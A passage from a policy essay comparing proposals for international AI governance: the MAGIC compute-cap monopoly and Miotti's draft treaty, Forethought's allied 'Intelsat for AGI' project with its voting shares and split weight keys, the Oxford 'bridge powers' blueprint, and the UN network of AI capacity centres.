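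Outside researchers would have even less contact with the model. The compute bank would let them use processing power remotely, monitored by staff, but would not give them access to MAGIC's AI. They could not send the model ordinary queries because the facility has no internet connection. They could still submit written questions for staff to put to the model, and staff could check the answers before sending them out. This would be slow, but the cattle laboratory could probably wait a few weeks, and it would at least have some say in what MAGIC worked on. Such a procedure would make the proposal fairer without changing the security rules much.

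### The companion papers

Two other papers from late 2023 add detail to the plan. Both now list Andrea Miotti as the only author, although *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists Akash Wasil as co-author of each. Miotti wrote the first, *Taking control* (2023), for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held that November. It gives MAGIC more power. MAGIC would not only run the only advanced laboratory but also set the limit for everyone else and certify the national regulators who supervised a middle tier of models. Companies in that tier would have to show that their systems were safe before building them.

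MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a model already in use. Governments would practise it, and in one suggested drill, officials would contact OpenAI and take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Countries that joined would get access to technical expertise, while those that refused could face sanctions and lose their supply of advanced chips. Miotti wanted one leading country to set a national limit first and most major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but there was no treaty by that date.

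The second paper, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), is a draft of the treaty itself. It sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires regulation from 10²¹ FLOP, for both military and civilian systems. It forbids possessing and using models above the limit as well as training them, so countries that signed it today would have to switch off most of the leading commercial models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI applications they consider safe. Existing users would lose much less under this version.

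The main obligations in Miotti's treaty include no exemption for MAGIC. The parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith about creating an international agency. The agency would enforce the treaty, study very powerful AI and adjust the training limits, and it could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI safely. Until then, the agency's host country would apparently have a duty to stop it from training anything above the limit. The promise to share benefits is a single sentence, which also commits the parties only to cooperate in good faith.

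The draft's definition of FLOP would also cause trouble, because it counts 32-bit operations and developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers. A company could argue that hardly any of its computation counted. Negotiators could easily correct this, but it shows that such a limit depends heavily on technical details that change every few years.

### Would a monopoly end the race?

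Hunt, a member of the British House of Lords, writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that each AI company feels compelled to speed ahead because its competitors are doing the same. Hunt also notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused. A ban that covered all of them would meet that condition, and it would end commercial racing towards AGI within any country that enforced it properly.

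Racing between states is harder to stop. If China stayed out of MAGIC, the members would be closing their own laboratories while China's kept running. Export controls on chips would slow China down but not stop it, as its existing AI industry shows. If the United States stayed out, the ban would achieve little, because the United States has most of the world's AI compute.

The countries that MAGIC needs most would also give up the most. A state with no AI developer would lose nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, and would gain a share of the benefits. China would give up its own programme, but its strongest rival would stop too. The United States would give up its lead, so it would have good reason to join only if its leaders thought the lead was dangerous to Americans too, or that they were about to lose it.

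Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility, suggesting only that the United States and a few others could impose national bans first and then build a treaty on them. They point to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers had substitutes for many of those chemicals, but nobody has yet built the provably safe AI that would replace today's models.

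Even if every capable state joined, each would have to believe that the others were not cheating. Suppose a state would gain G from building AGI in secret, would lose P if inspectors caught it, and expects them to catch it with probability d. It will obey the ban only if

d × P > (1 − d) × G.

If the gain from cheating is ten times the penalty, inspectors must have a better than 91% chance of catching it to deter it. Many people expect AGI to determine which country is the most powerful in the world, so a factor of ten may be too low.

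Miotti would reject the premise that there is anything to gain. In his June 2026 essay for Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he argues that no country has an interest in anybody, including itself, developing a technology that could overpower its own security forces. If every government believed this, G would be negative and a treaty would need little policing. However, once MAGIC showed that people could control an AGI, every government would know that the gain was real, and the temptation to cheat would be greatest just when MAGIC was ready to share its results.

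Inspectors would have some advantages. Miotti points out in Persuasion that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from satellites, so a state would struggle to hide one. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

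Satellites cannot show what the chips inside a building are calculating. A country might declare a data centre for running permitted models and then use it for training. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. A run a thousand times larger, which is more likely to produce something new and dangerous, would take over nine months on the same chips. Inspectors with regular access could probably catch the larger run, but those relying on satellite images and customs records might miss it, especially if the country had also smuggled in chips.

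*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a more recent proposal to ban superintelligence, acknowledges in its preamble that stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". Miotti's treaty would require states to report where they keep large numbers of chips, but it leaves the rules for visits by independent evaluators to later negotiations. Those rules would largely determine whether the monopoly worked. His treaty also lets members withdraw, so a state could learn from MAGIC, leave lawfully and start its own programme.

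### Is an exempt laboratory any safer?

Some people who want a strict limit on AI object to MAGIC itself. They support the limit because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an AI system that can escape human control is just as dangerous whether it belongs to a company, an army or an international organisation. An exemption for MAGIC is also hard to justify to governments, because countries will want to exceed the limit for their own important projects if doing so is safe, and MAGIC should not exceed it if it isn't. A rule with no exceptions would be simpler to explain and defend.

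Proponents of MAGIC can reply that safety depends partly on the circumstances in which people work. A laboratory with no rivals could spend five years on one model, cut it off from the internet and abandon it if the tests went badly, whereas a company that did the same would lose its customers. This is a good reason to think MAGIC would be less dangerous than the companies are now, but it does not show that MAGIC would be safer than a ban with no exemption.

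To justify MAGIC over a complete ban, proponents must instead argue that somebody has to learn how to control advanced AI. Otherwise the world would have to enforce the ban forever, while better algorithms made it easier to break. But researchers could do much of the work on control using models below the limit. MAGIC could start with those models and exceed the limit only after its members agreed it was ready. This is the better version of the plan, and the draft treaty seems to follow it.

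A monopoly still leaves the problem of deciding when MAGIC is ready. Miotti would require "compelling affirmative evidence" of safety, but writes that AI experts do not know how to provide it. MAGIC's own researchers would supply most of this evidence after spending years preparing to build the next model. Even without a race, ambition and the wish to justify a large budget would give them reasons to take risks, so an outside body should judge the evidence.

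### Concentrated power

If MAGIC built a system that could do most economic work, whoever controlled the consortium would have enormous power over everyone else, and the ban would have removed any rival that might check it. A few large members could use the consortium to dominate the rest, or governments could find it very hard to overrule its managers.

Proponents answer that power over AI is already concentrated. Miotti quotes the investor Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce, as saying it felt wrong that a small group of companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth "without democratic oversight". Proponents also argue that MAGIC would be open to all countries, including many that now have no influence over AI.

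The first answer is a fair criticism of the companies, but they at least compete with one another, and governments can regulate them. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models showed how quickly a government can act. MAGIC would have no competitor and no higher authority. The second answer depends on voting rules that nobody has written. Membership would give a small country very little protection if three large ones could outvote or ignore it.

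Dividing MAGIC's powers would help. In *Taking control*, it would run the laboratory, set the limit for everyone else and help operate the kill switch, so it would regulate a field in which it alone was exempt. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and others published in 2024, suggests separate bodies for these jobs: a council to make political decisions, a commission to give scientific advice, an agency to monitor compliance, a laboratory to do joint research, and another body to settle disputes.

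The voting rules could also make it easier to stop MAGIC than to let it proceed. For example, any five members might be able to halt a training run, while starting one would require the support of three-quarters. This would frustrate the researchers and might leave MAGIC idle for long periods. That is acceptable to people who think a mistake could cause human extinction, but less attractive to countries that joined for the medicines. None of these rules would prevent a powerful state from seizing the building, and Singapore could do little to stop it.

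### Miotti's campaign in 2026

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* presents prohibition as the way to prevent human extinction. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments in September not to wait for "another warning shot".

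Miotti's most detailed recent account of the politics is *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British radio station LBC from the same month. He argues that the United States and its allies should ban superintelligence at home and seek bilateral agreements with other countries. They would use their control over chips to verify those agreements, and would deter anyone who tried to build it elsewhere. He adds, "That does not mean a global regulator."

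The campaign has had some success in Britain. Alex Sobel, a member of parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence and require the government to promote an international ban. More than 70 parliamentarians then called on the prime minister to adopt it. ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with both parties in the US Congress.

Miotti's current version of this position does not include a consortium. Neither the LBC article nor the June essay proposes an international laboratory, and he rejects a global regulator, which rules out one of the main jobs that *Taking control* gave to MAGIC. His reasoning has also changed. In 2023 he wanted MAGIC to find out how to control powerful AI, but in Persuasion he writes that no technical solution is in sight and that research on control is falling far behind the growth in AI's abilities.

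However, he does not repudiate MAGIC in these articles. The current version of *Taking control*, dated 30 September 2025, still recommends it. That is weak evidence of his views in 2025, because the text also describes the November 2023 summit as a future event, so he may have changed little except the date and the list of authors.

ControlAI's longer plan from 2024, *A Narrow Path*, falls between the two positions. It would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create international institutions to maintain stability, and finally develop powerful AI that stayed under human control. Commenters on the plan discussed an international laboratory called GUARD, which one compared to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. A consortium could therefore return at a later stage. The October 2025 open letter that Miotti cites in support of a ban would also allow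 work to resume. According to Hunt, its signatories wanted a prohibition until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it.

MAGIC would have taken frontier AI away from companies and given every member state a claim on the results. Miotti's 2026 proposal has no plan for sharing the benefits, and it would let companies continue to develop AI for defence, science and business as long as it fell short of superintelligence. A foreign laboratory that wanted to use a frontier model would still need permission from the company that owned it, and perhaps from the US government.

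## Joint AGI projects run by allied states

A few allied governments could build AGI together without waiting for the rest of the world to accept a ban. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a project run by a group of democracies, with the United States holding most of the votes. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of middle powers without the United States or China.

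### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought named its proposed project after Intelsat, the consortium of states that built the first worldwide satellite network. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. It tentatively considers the project feasible and desirable, but it expects many of the details to be wrong and does not currently plan to develop the idea further.

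The project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and already have procedures for sharing secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the best chips but would not be a founder, because including it would make China less likely to join. Taiwan and China could both buy in later.

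Each member's votes would match its equity, the share of the project it owns. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. The project would reserve 10% for all countries "in good standing" and sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members, companies and individuals.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what values it has, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether an outside country is in good standing. In Forethought's summary, two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree, but its draft treaty omits this condition.

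The project would hire one or more private companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the technical work. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, and it would own the resulting models. Companies could also invest and take profits, but could not vote. Anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP would need the project's permission and would have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC proposal, which would let much more commercial AI development continue.

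A non-member would be in good standing if it verifiably stayed below the same limit and did not attack members. Its people could pay to send queries to models the project had opened to outsiders, and its firms could trade in products made with AI. It would also receive some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

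The draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips, meaning Nvidia H100s or better, as a benefit of membership. A non-member that behaved well could therefore query the project's models but could not equip its own modern AI data centre. Unless the project voted to release a model, members would not receive its weights either, and their laboratories would use the same kind of query service as everyone else's.

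Half of the 10% reserve would be split equally among qualifying countries, and the other half would be divided by population. Suppose, for illustration, that the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and nearly every country qualified. A country of 10 million people would get about $33 per person from the reserve, and India would get about $6. The United States would receive roughly $1,500 per person from its 52% share, though it would also have paid for most of the project.

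Forethought worries that the United States might seize the project once it had AGI. To guard against this, its proposal would place only half of the computing power on American soil and give the leaders of every founding country access to "kill switches" for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, possibly using Shamir's secret sharing. In this method, the key is one value on a curve, and each founder holds a different point on it. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five learn nothing about it.

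This would protect a stored model better than one in use. A data centre has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and a government whose soldiers controlled the building might be able to copy them. Forethought concedes that the United States might also refuse the kill switches. A milder version would let each founding state own some of the chips and destroy only those.

### How Intelsat divided votes and access

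In 1961 the United States committed to a worldwide satellite system. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the US, planned a private one. But most of its international traffic was with Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, and its satellites would have needed expensive ground stations. The government wanted to win poor countries over during the Cold War, so it preferred an international consortium and pushed for satellites that worked with simpler ground stations.

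Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules in Intelsat's 1964 interim agreements. Members' investments and votes were based on their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

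On fourteen important matters, the United States needed the agreement of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. On certain subjects, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

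Members had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data and could own their ground stations. They won contracts in proportion to their investment only if their price and quality were competitive. Intelsat could not charge some countries more than others, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. This pricing rule was good for access, but it was also one reason rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

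Forethought's design ties votes to money alone, so India might have hundreds of millions of users and hardly any votes. Under Intelsat's rules, a country that came to rely heavily on satellites could gain influence over them. Basing votes on use would be harder for AI than for satellites, because a government could raise its share by sending millions of pointless queries, but it would give large, poor countries a better claim to influence.

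The 1964 agreements were temporary. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. Forethought proposes copying this approach, with a permanent treaty due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The United States accepted the deal in 1964 partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. AGI could instead widen that lead, and Forethought acknowledges that a country whose dominance was growing might not agree to give up influence later.

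### A contested request for access

Suppose a laboratory wants to use the project's models to work on a cattle vaccine, but a member state accuses the laboratory's country of hacking it. The laboratory can query the models only if the members rule that its country is in good standing, and that ruling is a major decision.

Forethought sets the American share at 52% and the other founders' combined share at 15%. The other figures here are invented for illustration. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together hold 6 points, Germany holds 3, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands together hold 6. Other member countries have bought 13 points and companies have bought 10. Company shares carry no votes, and presumably the reserved 10% does not either. That leaves 80 voting points, two-thirds of which is 53.3.

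| Who votes for access | Voting points | Founders in favour | Under the draft treaty | If six founders must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52 (65%) | 1 of 9 | Refused | Refused |
| All the Five Eyes countries | 58 (72.5%) | 5 of 9 | Granted | Refused |
| The Five Eyes countries and Germany | 61 (76%) | 6 of 9 | Granted | Granted |
| Everyone except the US | 28 (35%) | 8 of 9 | Refused | Refused |

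The laboratory cannot get access if the United States objects. If the United States supports it, the outcome may depend on a condition that is in the summary but that Forethought left out of the treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and its four English-speaking allies could grant access by themselves, but under the summary they would need a sixth founder. They would also miss Intelsat's voting threshold, because the four allies hold only 7.5% of the votes, well short of the required 12.5%.

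The omission matters even more at the beginning. Before any of the 23% was sold, the United States would have 52 of 67 voting points, or 78%, and could make every major decision alone. Even if the reserved 10% carried votes, the American share would be 67.5%, just above two-thirds. The same problem would return if companies bought 12 of the 23 points, because their shares would carry no votes and the United States would hold a larger part of the remaining votes. A final treaty should therefore include the founders' condition or count the American share against all equity.

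It should also specify what happens in a deadlock. If a country kept its standing until two-thirds of the votes and six founders were against it, the laboratory would keep its access as long as the United States or any four founders supported its government. Without a rule for deadlocks, a new applicant and an accused country could both wait indefinitely. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include the price of queries, so the United States could apparently set it alone.

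### National, private and UN-led alternatives

Forethought compares an allied project with three other ways of developing AGI.

| Alternative | What an allied project might do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limit any one country's power; win more legitimacy; share more benefits; gain a larger lead and so more time to pause | Fall behind or make dangerous mistakes through bureaucracy; keep secrets |
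| Private companies under regulation | Reduce racing by creating a monopoly; protect the models through government involvement | Prevent abuse of concentrated power; innovate |
| A UN-led project | Get started at all; make fewer concessions to authoritarian states; avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Win legitimacy; include China, without which there could be a race or conflict |

The advantage over a purely American project depends on allies having a real veto. The founders' condition would give them one on major decisions, but without it they might take part with no power to block anything. The advantage over private companies depends more on whether AGI arrives suddenly. Forethought wants a monopoly mainly so that the developer can slow down for a few months while AI is rapidly improving itself.

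Forethought has become less sure that this will be necessary. In a note to *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, it says it now thinks it more likely both that improvements in AI software alone will cause a fairly muted acceleration and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what people want. Both changes favour regulated companies. Its other doubts concern poor decisions, bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual such a government would be.

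The United States might join an allied project to share costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought admits many of these threats are far-fetched today, but thinks they would become more credible if governments believed AGI was close and that a country without it might lose all its power. It suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition first and then bargain with the United States, so a middle-power project could be a step towards an allied one.

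### The Oxford blueprint for "bridge powers"

The Oxford blueprint has 29 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Holger Hoos, who has accused the European Commission of misusing the CERN label. It calls its intended members "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and compute but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It does not list the countries.

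They argue that if these states rely on American or Chinese AI, they expose their data and may lose the service, but if they avoid foreign AI, they may fall behind in business, science and defence. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models later provided a clear example of the risks of dependency.

The members would have a lot of catching up to do, according to the blueprint's figures. In Epoch AI's data on GPU clusters for October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 combined. Even if those six pooled all their chips, they would have about a fourteenth of the American total.

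Abecassis and colleagues do not propose a budget, but they project the cost of staying at the frontier from past trends.

| Cost in billions of US dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These projections assume that the cost of a training run grows 2.4-fold each year and the cost of a cluster 1.9-fold. A partnership that built one leading cluster each year from 2026 to 2028 would spend about $37 billion, close to what the EU hopes to raise for its gigafactories. A group of rich countries could afford that, but the real cost would be much higher. The training figures exclude staff costs, and a leading developer may have to pay for several runs a year as well as many failed experiments.

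Abecassis and colleagues urge caution about the projections and cite much higher ones. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, forecast a cost of $5–10 billion for a single run by 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft's planned $13 billion cluster would also cost more than the blueprint's figure for 2027.

The partnership would start building this capacity with European supercomputers and the gigafactories, and might rent machines at first. The blueprint expected five gigafactories to have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the first may not open until late 2028, so the partnership would need other machines for at least its first two years. Whichever machines it used, most of the chips would come from American companies.

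On talent, the blueprint points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people who left those countries long ago for jobs in California. They might return for a good salary and a worthwhile project, but the count gives little indication of how many would.

### Members' rights to a jointly built model

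The Oxford partnership would have a few central facilities, with other computing sites spread among its members. Governments would oversee its appointed leaders, who would have enough freedom to act quickly. It could also include research partners that are less involved than the founders. The blueprint does not set voting shares, thresholds or a procedure for admitting members.

The founders would also decide whether to license the models, run a central service for members, publish the weights or combine these methods. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration. Members might all receive the same rights, or each member's rights might grow with its contribution of money, compute, data or researchers. Domestic firms would have guaranteed, cheap access and could adapt the models for their own products.

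Equal licences would suit small members, while licences based on contributions would attract large ones. A country that contributed only a few excellent researchers might do badly under a contribution-based rule unless somebody valued their work generously. Under either rule, the cattle-vaccine laboratory would have no right to the models if its country stayed outside the project. Abecassis and colleagues hope that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else, but this is a weaker assurance than Forethought's written promise of queries and profits.

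Some proposals for joint AGI projects cite CERN as a precedent for giving states licences and access in proportion to their contributions. CERN is a good precedent only for the payments, because a state that pays more does not get more machine time for its scientists. If a partnership copied CERN, a researcher from a small contributor would have the same chance of access as one from Germany.

Airbus is a better precedent for a commercial product. Forethought describes it as a joint venture by France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, created partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners, and says it now has most of the market. But Airbus sells to any airline that can pay, so its founders did not need a rule for sharing aircraft. It also had decades to catch up, since it was founded in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Even if an AI partnership needed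 only a tenth of that time, its rivals would release several new generations of models before it caught up.

### Slow decisions, leaks and China

Governments set up Intelsat only two years after the US satellite law of 1962. They were quick because the United States was eager, left the UN and poor countries out of the first talks, and postponed the hardest questions. Two years is still a long time in AI, because at the growth rate given in the Oxford blueprint, the cost of a leading training run would rise almost sixfold in that time.

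Once running, Forethought's project could decide most things quickly because the United States could outvote the other members. The Oxford partnership has no dominant member, so it would need to delegate much more to its managers. Its founders could agree on a mission and a multi-year budget, then leave governments only a few decisions, such as admitting members and releasing weights. The partnership would probably fail if every member government had to approve each training run.

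More partners also mean more people who could leak. A commenter on the forum version of the satellite report, *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, thinks that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Splitting the key helps with one part of the problem. If each of nine founders independently had a 1% chance of losing its piece in a given year, the chance of a thief getting at least six pieces would be about one in 12 billion. The more realistic dangers are therefore that someone steals the complete weights from a data centre that runs the model, or that researchers leak the methods they know. Limiting both the weights and the methods to a few sites would reduce the risk, but the founders would then have to trust whoever guarded those sites.

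Intelsat had a milder version of this problem, since American controls on military technology made it hard for the consortium to get technical information from military satellite systems. Forethought proposes giving founders full access to the technology and later members less. A country that joined later could therefore invest billions and still learn little about how the models work.

China could join Forethought's project but would have little reason to. Even if it bought the entire 23%, it would have too few votes to block a major decision and would have to put its own frontier programme under the project's control. If it refused, it could lose all AI-related trade with members, which would probably push it to build its own AGI faster. Forethought recognises this danger but thinks the United States would reject China as a founder. Both judgements are plausible, so the project would more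 likely end up in a race with China than hold a monopoly.

The Oxford partnership could start without China or the United States because it would not ask either to stop anything, but it would add a third competitor. Its members hope to compete on reliability, which may lead others to improve their own standards. They could come under pressure to release a model early if their voters saw them spending tens of billions and still losing.

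### Could middle powers keep up?

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, believes catching up would probably cost too much for any single middle power. ECFR's *Capability club* recommends that middle powers share the cost and look for cheaper technical methods. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep meaningful control over their technology.

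Supporters disagree about how much a middle-power project must spend. Abecassis and colleagues would invest in new methods, especially for reliable reasoning, because more compute may not remain the best route to progress. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay written just after the June shutdown, argues that a country that truly wants its own frontier AI must compete using methods that already work. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". For now, he prefers that countries make themselves useful to the American AI industry and bargain for secure access, though he doubts that any ally can rely on that access.

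Leicht has the better argument if the aim is to replace American frontier models within a few years. A new method might save a lot of money, but a country can't plan its defence or hospitals around a discovery that hasn't happened. The Oxford plan is easier to defend as research with several possible benefits. Abecassis and colleagues point out that even a partnership that failed to reach the frontier would leave its members with trained people, good data and computing centres.

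A model somewhat behind the frontier could also be enough for many uses, and governments can already download one with open weights. The partnership therefore has to offer more, such as guaranteed updates, better support for members' languages or a model that governments can inspect from the start. These benefits are worthwhile but may not justify the full cost of a frontier programme.

### Steps by governments in 2026

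Governments moved further towards the Oxford design than towards Forethought's. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition against AI risks, and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The proposal concerned safety and did not include a shared laboratory or equity. The later Paris call for AI safety and security was a set of promises. When Canada announced its support, six governments, including Canada and France, and ten companies had backed the call, but the American and Chinese governments had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

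Canada has come closest to adopting the bridge-power argument as policy. Its June strategy calls for a coalition of democracies that "pool research, talent, compute and procurement power", according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). *Canada launches 'AI for All Strategy' to boost sovereignty, create jobs* (Aydogan, 2026) lists a new Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany among the country's growing partnerships.

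In September the two countries promised up to C$150 million and €100 million for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory in Montreal. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) explains that LawZero is developing AI that predicts and explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. The two governments are funding the sort of technical bet the Oxford blueprint recommends, though a non-profit runs the laboratory.

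Canada is also investing up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, an AI company that is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. According to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*, the government will pay in stages and invest alongside Nvidia, Bell and the German Schwarz Group. The full amount would pay for roughly one leading training run, by the Oxford blueprint's 2026 estimate. Canada's November budget added plans for 500 megawatts of computing capacity for Canadian AI companies, but Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that the government has not yet announced how it will allocate this capacity.

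The most substantial joint project is the European Future AI Initiative. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described plans for a non-profit laboratory that still lacked a location, a leader and settled funding. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it on 2 December with support from the European Commission. *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (Libnanews) puts its resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including AMD, have pledged €800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help instead of cash.

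The seven states are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips were H100s, a full year's allowance would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, roughly a seventh of the threshold at which Forethought's treaty would require permission. The laboratory could do serious research with this, but it would struggle to train a frontier model while also running other projects.

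A consortium of the states will hold the computing capacity and own the laboratory. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and divide computing time among the projects, while an advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs helps write the rules for using public compute. Other states may join the consortium. The founders say they favour open science, but they also want to create companies from the results. They have not decided who may use the models or whether to publish the weights.

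## The UN network of AI capacity centres

The UN network of AI capacity centres opened in July 2026, starting with the countries that have almost no AI infrastructure. A joint AGI project, by contrast, would exclude most countries or at best let them buy queries. The worldwide laboratories and consortia that others have proposed do not yet exist.

### The advisory body's report

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB) for a year from October 2023. The United Nations chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. They worked in government, business, universities and civil society but served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions did not bind any government. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

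The HLAB made seven recommendations. Four deal mainly with governing AI: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The other three, which the HLAB grouped as "common benefits", are a network of capacity centres, a global fund and a framework for sharing training data.

These two aims support each other. At a session of India's AI summit in February 2026, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese member of the HLAB, said that some countries attend international talks on AI without understanding its risks and opportunities. He described the network as a way to help them catch up and build their own AI sectors (Digital Watch, *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, transcript, 2026).

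The HLAB found that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country, though it treated this as a rough guide because most of those clusters lack the GPUs that advanced AI requires. It called it "unrealistic to promise access to compute" that even the richest countries and companies struggled to get. Instead, it wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" by ensuring that every country had some minimum capacity.

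In August 2024, about 70 experts rated 13 obstacles that poorer countries face in using AI for development. Weak infrastructure and a shortage of compute ranked highest, followed by difficulty training and keeping skilled people. Lack of access to existing models ranked eighth, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5. The experts answered before American developers began withholding their best models, so they might rate that obstacle higher now. But a clinic without reliable internet would still have the same main problem.

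### What Recommendation 4 would provide

Recommendation 4 calls for a network of UN-affiliated centres that would share trainers, compute and training data. The network is meant for researchers and social entrepreneurs (people who start ventures for a public purpose) who want to apply AI to a local problem.

A team in a country with little compute could use another centre's machines to train or adapt a model, then test it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where mistakes do no harm. Students and officials could take online courses, and promising individuals could take fellowships at universities or technology companies. The centres would also teach public officials how to govern AI.

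The HLAB wanted at least one or two centres in each region. A centre might specialise in one kind of training, host a sandbox or run a computing cluster for the others. The UN's AI office would connect the centres and help negotiate access to compute. Universities and companies that wanted to contribute could join through the nearest centre or through an international organisation.

Much of the compute would come from existing machines, which are often idle and soon become outdated. The HLAB proposed sharing their idle time, but recognised that different hardware does not easily work together and that owners need priority for urgent jobs such as weather forecasts. It cited a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run with rented chips. It said owning the chips would have cost many times less, presumably if the company had spread their price over several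 years of use.

Under Recommendation 4, the centres would provide compute, data and training, but it is much less clear who would get them. The HLAB did not say how poor or short of compute a country would have to be to qualify, or who would choose between two research teams that wanted the same machine. It also wanted risk assessments and tests built into the training, which would catch careless mistakes better than deliberate misuse.

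### A "distributed-CERN"

The HLAB suggested that a "distributed-CERN" for AI, spread across many countries and regions, could widen access to tools and expertise. It described this as an encouraging prospect but did not develop a design.

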